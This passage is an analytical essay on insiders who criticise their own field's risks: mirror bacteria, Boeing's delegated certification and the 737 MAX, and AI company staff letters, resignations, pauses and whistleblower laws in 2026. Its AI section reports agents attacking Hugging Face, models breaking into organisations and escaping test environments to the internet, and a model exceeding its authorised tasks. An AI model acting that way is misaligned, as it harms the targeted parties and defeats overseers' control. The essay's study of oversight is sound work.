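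Scientific academies responded to the births by setting up an international commission. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019), in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, called the commission premature because it would set the global agenda without being globally representative. Cobb reports that germline editing is now illegal in most countries. In November 2026, however, Wits University described a national dialogue on whether South Africa should ever allow it.

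### Mirror life

Most of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and DNA of "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not be able to infect it.

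In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in many species of plants and animals, including humans. *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life* (Hunt, 2024) reports that they had been sceptical of the danger until they studied it. Several had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The scientists recommended that nobody conduct or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They did not object to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, some of which could make longer-lasting drugs.

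The warning about mirror organisms is in some ways a better example of practitioner-led criticism than Asilomar. The scientists spoke up at least a decade before anyone could build such an organism, and some gave up an ambition of their own before an industry had formed around it. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages, so other experts could check their reasoning. The danger is still uncertain because nobody has ever observed a mirror organism. British scientific advisers have pointed out that its reversed molecules might help it evade immune systems but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026).

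Funders have begun to respond. The US National Science Foundation awarded two grants linked to mirror life in 2019. Since the warning, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder, has said it will not support efforts to create mirror organisms, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. John Glass, who helped build the first cell with a synthetic genome, wants laws as well. In February 2025 about 300 people, including activists and participants from Africa, South America and China, met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. They issued 27 appeals on subjects including mirror life, but each appeal needed the support of only a tenth of those present.

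Governments have mostly received advice, which does not bind them or any laboratory. KZ24.news reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror cells could spread past natural barriers, and that in July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. Specialists in biology and regulation discussed the problem at a conference in Singapore on 28 September. *The Economist* has urged countries to agree not to fund mirror organisms, to monitor orders for the unusual ingredients needed to make them, and to restrict AI systems that could help make them. Monitoring would create a chokepoint like the one for synthetic DNA, but would inconvenience far fewer legitimate customers.

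For now, funders may be able to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria by refusing to pay for it. Hunt reports that building one within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which no scientist could pay for alone or easily hide. But many biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from lifeless molecules, and in theory the same methods would work with mirror-image molecules. As that research succeeds, the cost of a mirror cell will fall, and a scientist as determined as He Jiankui may no longer need a large funder's approval.

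## Boeing engineers who certified aircraft for the regulator

An engineer at an aircraft manufacturer who finds a danger may have to delay a product that her employer has already sold, whereas Paul Berg could postpone his experiment because no customer was waiting for it. In the United States, some of these engineers have an official duty to find such dangers. The law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's employees to determine, on the agency's behalf, that a design meets the safety rules. This arrangement, called delegated certification, gives criticism by practitioners legal force, but the manufacturer still pays these engineers.

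### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. People who have spent years on a flight-control system usually know it better than any official, and the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to recheck everything. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

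The safety record was excellent. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year, and accidents killed one passenger in that whole period. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, but the record makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in itself. There was a warning, however, in January 2013, when the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery failures involving fire or smoke. Investigators of one of the failures found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had not noticed the omission.

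By then the FAA had changed how it delegated. It used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme it created in 2005, it authorises a company, which appoints and manages its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, and its managers and advisers passed the representatives' questions to the FAA. This saved the FAA time but gave it less direct contact with them. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

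The programme was supposed to leave new and safety-critical designs to the FAA. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks.

### How MCAS changed during development

Boeing began the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The existing 737 sat too low for the larger engines the MAX needed, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres, the new position tended to push the nose up, and the pilot's controls didn't resist as smoothly as the rules require. To fix this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but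 MCAS used only one at a time.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | Nothing about this test |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system, speed trim; an authorised representative agreed | MCAS existed, as a modification of speed trim |
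| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version | FAA test pilots knew, but the offices for Boeing oversight and pilot training did not |
| June 2016 | A test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, and a representative questioned whether pilots could counteract them | Nothing about the representative's concern |

Certification rules require that a "catastrophic" failure be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours and that no single fault can cause it. If Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic, MCAS could not have relied on one sensor. Boeing rated it much less severe in normal flight because the company assumed pilots would react far faster than the one in the simulator had. Several representatives knew about the slow reaction but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to.

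Boeing's own records explain the 2013 plan. An employee wrote that if the company presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it new. That may be true, but the FAA could know the name without understanding what the software did. Democratic staff wrote the House report, so it is reasonable to treat its judgements with some caution. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned, also found that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments.

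The most important change was the 2016 redesign, which let MCAS also act at low speeds, such as just after take-off, and move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. Hours after managers approved this version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who handled the request didn't know about the redesign. Boeing's chief engineer on the project later said he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

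People at Boeing raised the right questions. Engineers questioned the use of a single sensor in 2015, and a representative asked in 2016 what effect false readings would have. His colleagues largely dismissed the question. They reviewed the concern about repeated activation, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. These cases support the claim that builders see dangers first, but Boeing decided whether the concerns were serious.

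### The two crashes

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructs the crashes largely from the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident reports. The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain didn't mention this remedy in the maintenance log.

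On 29 October 2018 a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea 13 minutes into the flight, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

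Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November, between the crashes, but the software still relied on one sensor. Poor maintenance contributed to the first crash, and the FAA later revoked the certificate of the company that had rebuilt the sensor. But a safe design has to allow for sensor failures.

### What the surveys can show

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also describes the 39% as having "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim, because an engineer might perceive potential pressure in a tight deadline even if nobody had told her to approve anything.

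The survey can't show that pressure changed a particular decision or caused the failure over MCAS. Without results from other manufacturers or earlier years, it also can't show whether 39% was unusual. And people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. For example, only 1,814 of 7,147 people answered the FAA's survey of its own safety staff in 2019 and 2020, and 49% of those who did said they didn't report safety concerns because nobody would address them. The share among all 7,147 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the others agreed, to 87%, if all of them did.

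A survey could also understate the problem, since some frightened employees won't admit their fear to their employer. The 29% is perhaps the more useful result, because if many representatives fear the consequences of complaining, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they aren't under pressure. Two former heads of the 737 MAX programme knew of the survey but told investigators that they didn't consider undue pressure a significant issue.

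In November 2018 the FAA began a formal action against Boeing over undue pressure on the representatives who certified aircraft for the agency. The action was unrelated to the Lion Air crash. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied, and the FAA rejected its response. The agency opened two more investigations of possible pressure in 2019 and 2020.

### Repairs since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It required the FAA to approve each new representative, banned supervisors from interfering with representatives' work and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024) explains that the act also ordered an expert review of companies with delegated authority. When the experts reported in February 2024, the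 FAA had still not finished a safety management standard for manufacturers that the act required, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

The expert panel found that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising the management of its representatives. But the company could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom it furloughs, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). Koenig (2024) reported that employees who checked Boeing's planes also doubted that they could raise problems safely. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepted them all in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

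On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its report, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Factory workers had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. According to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*, the panel wrote that such quality problems "amplified" its concerns, though it didn't investigate the accident.

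The accident is poor evidence against delegation, however, because the FAA's own inspectors had certified the Alaska Airlines plane. The agency took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for every 737 MAX in 2019. Such a certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, while a type certificate approves the design itself. Inspectors can easily overlook missing bolts behind a cabin wall in a final inspection.

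The FAA also took back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. It tried to return that authority in 2023, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the decision lacked objective criteria and rested on only three inspections, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. The next attempt was more careful. The FAA (2026) reports that it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years in May 2025. From September, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months in which the two groups made similar findings about production quality, Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates on 20 July 2026. The FAA still inspects the factories and monitors the company's safety culture.

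Having Boeing and the FAA inspect aircraft in alternating weeks was a sensible test, because the aircraft came from the same factories. Similar results suggest that Boeing's inspectors were about as strict as the FAA's. But Boeing knew it was being tested, and both groups could have missed the same faults. The test also concerned finished aircraft rather than designs, over which Boeing never lost all its delegated authority. It therefore provides little evidence of whether a representative would now stop a dangerous design like MCAS.

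### What a critic inside the company needs

Direct access to the regulator would have helped in 2016, but only if representatives had also been required to use it. They could stay silent about the test results partly because they had no duty to report them. A duty to report serious doubts, even about a design that meets the written rules, would also protect engineers, because it is harder to accuse someone of disloyalty for a report they had to make. The FAA would also have to share such reports among its offices. Its test pilots knew about the redesign, but other offices learned of it only after the first crash.

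Job protection has to cover pay, rankings and demotion as well as dismissal, because a manager can punish an engineer with a small raise or a bad ranking and claim another reason. The FAA could require someone outside the aircraft programme to set the certifying engineers' pay, or it could review any demotion itself. Gujarat went further by paying its pollution auditors from a central fund. But a similar fund would not make the engineers independent if they hoped to return to ordinary jobs at Boeing.

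Authority to stop work matters most before the company has spent much money. In 2019 FAA engineers objected when Boeing removed some lightning protection from the 787, but Boeing had already built wings to the new design, and FAA managers approved the change. An FAA official told the House committee's staff that he saw building the wings first as a way to game the system, because a refusal would have cost Boeing millions. The agency's safety chief answered that manufacturers build unapproved parts at their own financial risk. If a representative could pause a change until an FAA engineer had reviewed it, the company would have less to lose from a refusal. Some pauses would be unnecessary, and the company would have to accept those delays as part of delegation.

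None of these protections helps if the representative agrees with the company. The representative who accepted the 2013 plan for describing MCAS may have felt no pressure. Someone outside the company therefore still has to examine the important decisions.

### Could the FAA judge aircraft without delegation?

Defenders of delegation reply that without it, the regulator would lack the knowledge to judge an aircraft. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. The FAA could not repeat all of Boeing's work, and if it tried, its engineers would have less time for the riskiest parts.

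This argument supports keeping some delegation, but only weakly supports delegating almost everything. The FAA needed only a few engineers, not 40,000, to ask what MCAS would do if its only sensor failed, provided they understood flight controls and had an accurate description of the software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a special review, and that this would probably have revealed the danger.

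Direct access also requires more staff. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, about one for every 62 representatives. If each representative raised one question a month, each FAA engineer would need to answer about three every working day, on top of other duties. Boeing's managers filtered the questions partly for this reason. The international panel also warned that the FAA's engineers may have lacked the insight to assess the 737 MAX because they had not been involved enough in the work. The FAA therefore needs to do some certification itself, if only so that its engineers can recognise a bad answer from a manufacturer.

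## AI company staff as critics of their own work

The engineers who certified aircraft at Boeing had an official duty to look for dangers, and a regulator could act on what they found. Researchers at AI companies mostly have no such duty and no such regulator. They can argue with their managers, and if that fails they can sign a public letter or resign. They have some bargaining power, because few people can do their jobs and a rival would hire them.

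In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to give that reason to the employers they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those employers almost always become much more interested in the practice. This account makes Anthropic look good, but the mechanism is plausible, and it requires no law or public dispute.

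### Project Maven and OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's software helped analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Google left Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

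Staff faced a harder problem in 2026 than in 2018, when Google's employees had to persuade only their own company. After Anthropic refused terms the Pentagon wanted, the employees of several rival companies had to get all of them to refuse. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that Google and OpenAI were said to be negotiating to take Anthropic's place. The letter accused officials of dividing the companies by making each fear that another would give in.

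In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within about a week, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel anyone's earned shares. At least one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign, but the company changed its terms only after a journalist published them.

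In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the "Right to Warn" letter, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to accept anonymous reports, and not to retaliate against people who went public after internal channels had failed. Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little help because it mainly covers illegal acts, and many of the dangers they had in mind did not involve breaking the law. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they blamed broad confidentiality agreements for keeping their concerns inside the companies. Fifteen months later, California passed a law that met some of their demands.

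### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that no company or country will slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together don't exist.

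The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* relays an early count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and DeepMind, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their staff numbers on LinkedIn. The letter had remarkable support at the top, but it is weak evidence of what most employees think. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may have feared their employers, but others may only have wanted to avoid publicity.

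Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording. The companies' involvement makes it hard to treat the statement as staff criticism of management. It contained no demands on the companies, so they could endorse it without changing what they did.

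Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, complained that the letter's wording was too soft. He argued that if experts gave a bridge even a small chance of destroying civilisation, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising its potential for commuters. thezvi replies that the letter was deliberately vague so that people with very different fears could sign it. A blunter letter would probably have lost the senior signatories who made it news, but a government could agree with this one and still do very little.

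The US government has not yet built what the signatories requested, and its September agreement with China on AI does not slow AI development. It is unclear how much the letter was influenced by the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had acknowledged a week earlier. The letter doesn't mention the attack, and Anthropic linked its support to research it had published in June on AI systems that help to build their successors. The attack may only have added signatures to a letter that would have been published anyway.

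### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. In seven posts on X, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". The posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

Coxon argued that a company under pressure to race will eventually skip steps in its oversight. He did not reveal any particular wrongdoing, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He also thought that people at the companies used exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. He wanted the companies to agree on a pace, perhaps with a temporary ban on some improvements, and he urged researchers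 to "call for different conditions" at work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei, the chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." If the chief executive mostly agrees with the critic and the company carries on, a lack of information at the top isn't the obstacle.

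### Amodei's essay of September

Four days after the resignation, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

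Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how to prevent it. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on this research.

Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was to admit embedded evaluators, the second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the third was for governments to negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Amodei repeated most of Coxon's diagnosis but made any real slowdown depend on others. Rival companies would need an exemption from US antitrust law even to discuss a slowdown.

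Infobae also notes that the essay never names Coxon. The resignation may have hastened the essay or changed its tone, but Amodei gave the speed of progress and the incident as his reasons. He is unlikely to have worked out the whole plan in four days, though nobody outside Anthropic can check when he began.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the governments did not. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The second and third steps needed those governments, so the essay's clearest result was on the one step Anthropic could take without them, when METR agreed in October to assess the company.

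### Alexandr Wang's essay of November

Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He attacked the common view in his industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely. He wrote that companies would probably have to leave their "default path".

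Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) notes that Wang proposed no specific changes, whereas hours earlier Pachocki had suggested that laboratories agree on common limits based on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* says Wang left open whether Meta itself was on the default path.

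ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes a second post, in which Wang defended Meta's record after readers questioned his own part in the race. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had asked all laboratories to use most of their computing power for customers instead of for AI that improves itself. Both came before the essay, so they show what Meta was already willing to do, and there is no sign yet that the essay changed anything at Meta.

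### What made the companies pause

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work at least six times.

| Decision | Apparent prompt | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training that prepares its latest models for release, August | The attack on Hugging Face and doubts about its controls | After two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
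| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | After several weeks; the exact date is unclear |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Unclear |
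| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model, autumn | No incident, the company says; it wanted better security and alignment | Planned start in January 2027 |
| Anthropic holds back general releases of new frontier models, November | It could not detect misuse well enough | Still in force on 30 November |

OpenAI gives the August dates in its September post *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters reported on 28 September that The Wall Street Journal had broken the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. The sources disagree about the cause of the September pause. OpenAI points to the research model's escape on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

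Incidents or test results apparently prompted the first four decisions. No public account shows a regulator ordering any of the six. Lawmakers also reacted, but they had no power over individual training runs. The sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), but both companies had already paused some work by then. Outsiders also helped expose problems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

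Staff must have played some part, since employees run the tests and report bad results to managers. It is unclear whether they had to fight for the pauses or the managers agreed at once. The two groups also overlap. Pachocki signed the July letter and, as chief scientist, presumably has a large say in what OpenAI trains. Internal criticism that works may leave no public trace, so a count of letters and resignations will understate what staff achieve.

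The pauses were also short. The September one lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In that time OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found ways to reach the live internet, and the company repaired the flaws. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, and they said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to those. OpenAI evidently had enough time to fix known holes in the network, but far too little to find out why the models look for holes.

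Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version in February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some work in August and postponed a whole training run in the autumn. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, while staff and customers could have held Anthropic to its old promise.

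### A 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced one more restraint. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The aim is to give people time to study each model before the company uses it to build the next.

Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, and that the delayed training run freed staff to fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments and doesn't promise to keep them.

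In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day wait for each model generation absurdly short. If six more generations separate the start of full self-improvement from an extremely dangerous system, as Häggström supposes, Anthropic's rule would delay such a system by at most 6 × 14 = 84 days, and Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because engineers and older models could keep working during each wait.

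Competitors have not followed. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company can't make many such delays before it stops being one of the leaders.

### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

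California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most specific protection in the United States. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also accept anonymous internal reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform their directors every quarter.

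SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the law gives them no right to tell the public.

Coxon would probably have gained little from this protection. He worked on pretraining, so he might not have counted as a protected employee. He had seen no violation and described no specific dangerous system. He objected publicly, on X, to the ordinary, legal conduct of the whole industry. A law could hardly protect every such statement without also protecting the release of trade secrets, but it could protect general criticism that reveals none.

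The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover more people. As introduced, it would protect current employees, former employees and contractors, whatever their job. They could report a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Someone who lost a job for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to remove these rights.

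In the European Union, anyone with a professional connection to a developer can report violations of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish, through an encrypted channel that the Commission's AI Office opened in November 2025. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected these people from retaliation. It allows them to go to the press in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

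But the EU law covers only breaches of rules. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who sees her company ignore such a risk can still report that as a breach. The law doesn't cover a concern that the company is moving too fast while following every rule.

### Does the criticism serve the industry?

Sceptics suspect that warnings from inside AI companies are good for business, because a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful and investors may pay more for a share in it. Quartz called Amodei's January essay partly a positioning statement. After his September essay, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed to the tension between his warnings and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Anthropic listed on 19 November, 11 days before his next essay.

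Coxon's case is the best reply to the charge about money. He left Anthropic after four months, and its employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He could still hold shares in OpenAI, but attacking both companies by name would be unlikely to raise their value. Most people who signed the July letter may be just as sincere, but the letter is weaker evidence of it because they gave up nothing by signing.

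Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the more specific complaint that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date in November, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, where it described postponing a training run by more than a month to protect the model against theft. It presented the delay there as a business risk, but after the listing Amodei presented it as leadership on safety.

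The prospectus also makes Anthropic's account more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that the delay is probably real. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the essay came out, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

Another charge is that the companies want rules that keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that only rich laboratories can afford the lawyers, and that they would write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Some critics suspect that the real target is open-weight models, which anyone can use without paying Anthropic. The software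 developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic's name was missing from a July letter defending open models, though the company says it has never advocated a ban on them.

Amodei's proposal could protect incumbents in some ways, but it would also constrain them. It would apply only to frontier companies, so a start-up would be exempt until it caught up with them. States could still pass stricter laws, and companies that complied could still be sued for harm they caused. The waiting period would most set back the company with the best model for building the next one, which may well be Anthropic. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to meet all the requirements at once, while the older companies would have helped to design them. Le Pogam's question about the officials also deserves an answer, since an agency that can block any training run would have great power over the industry.

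Embedded evaluators could at least partly answer the complaint that pauses cannot be verified. They could confirm when a training run starts and whether the work Anthropic exempts as safety research is in fact safety research. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them all the access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.
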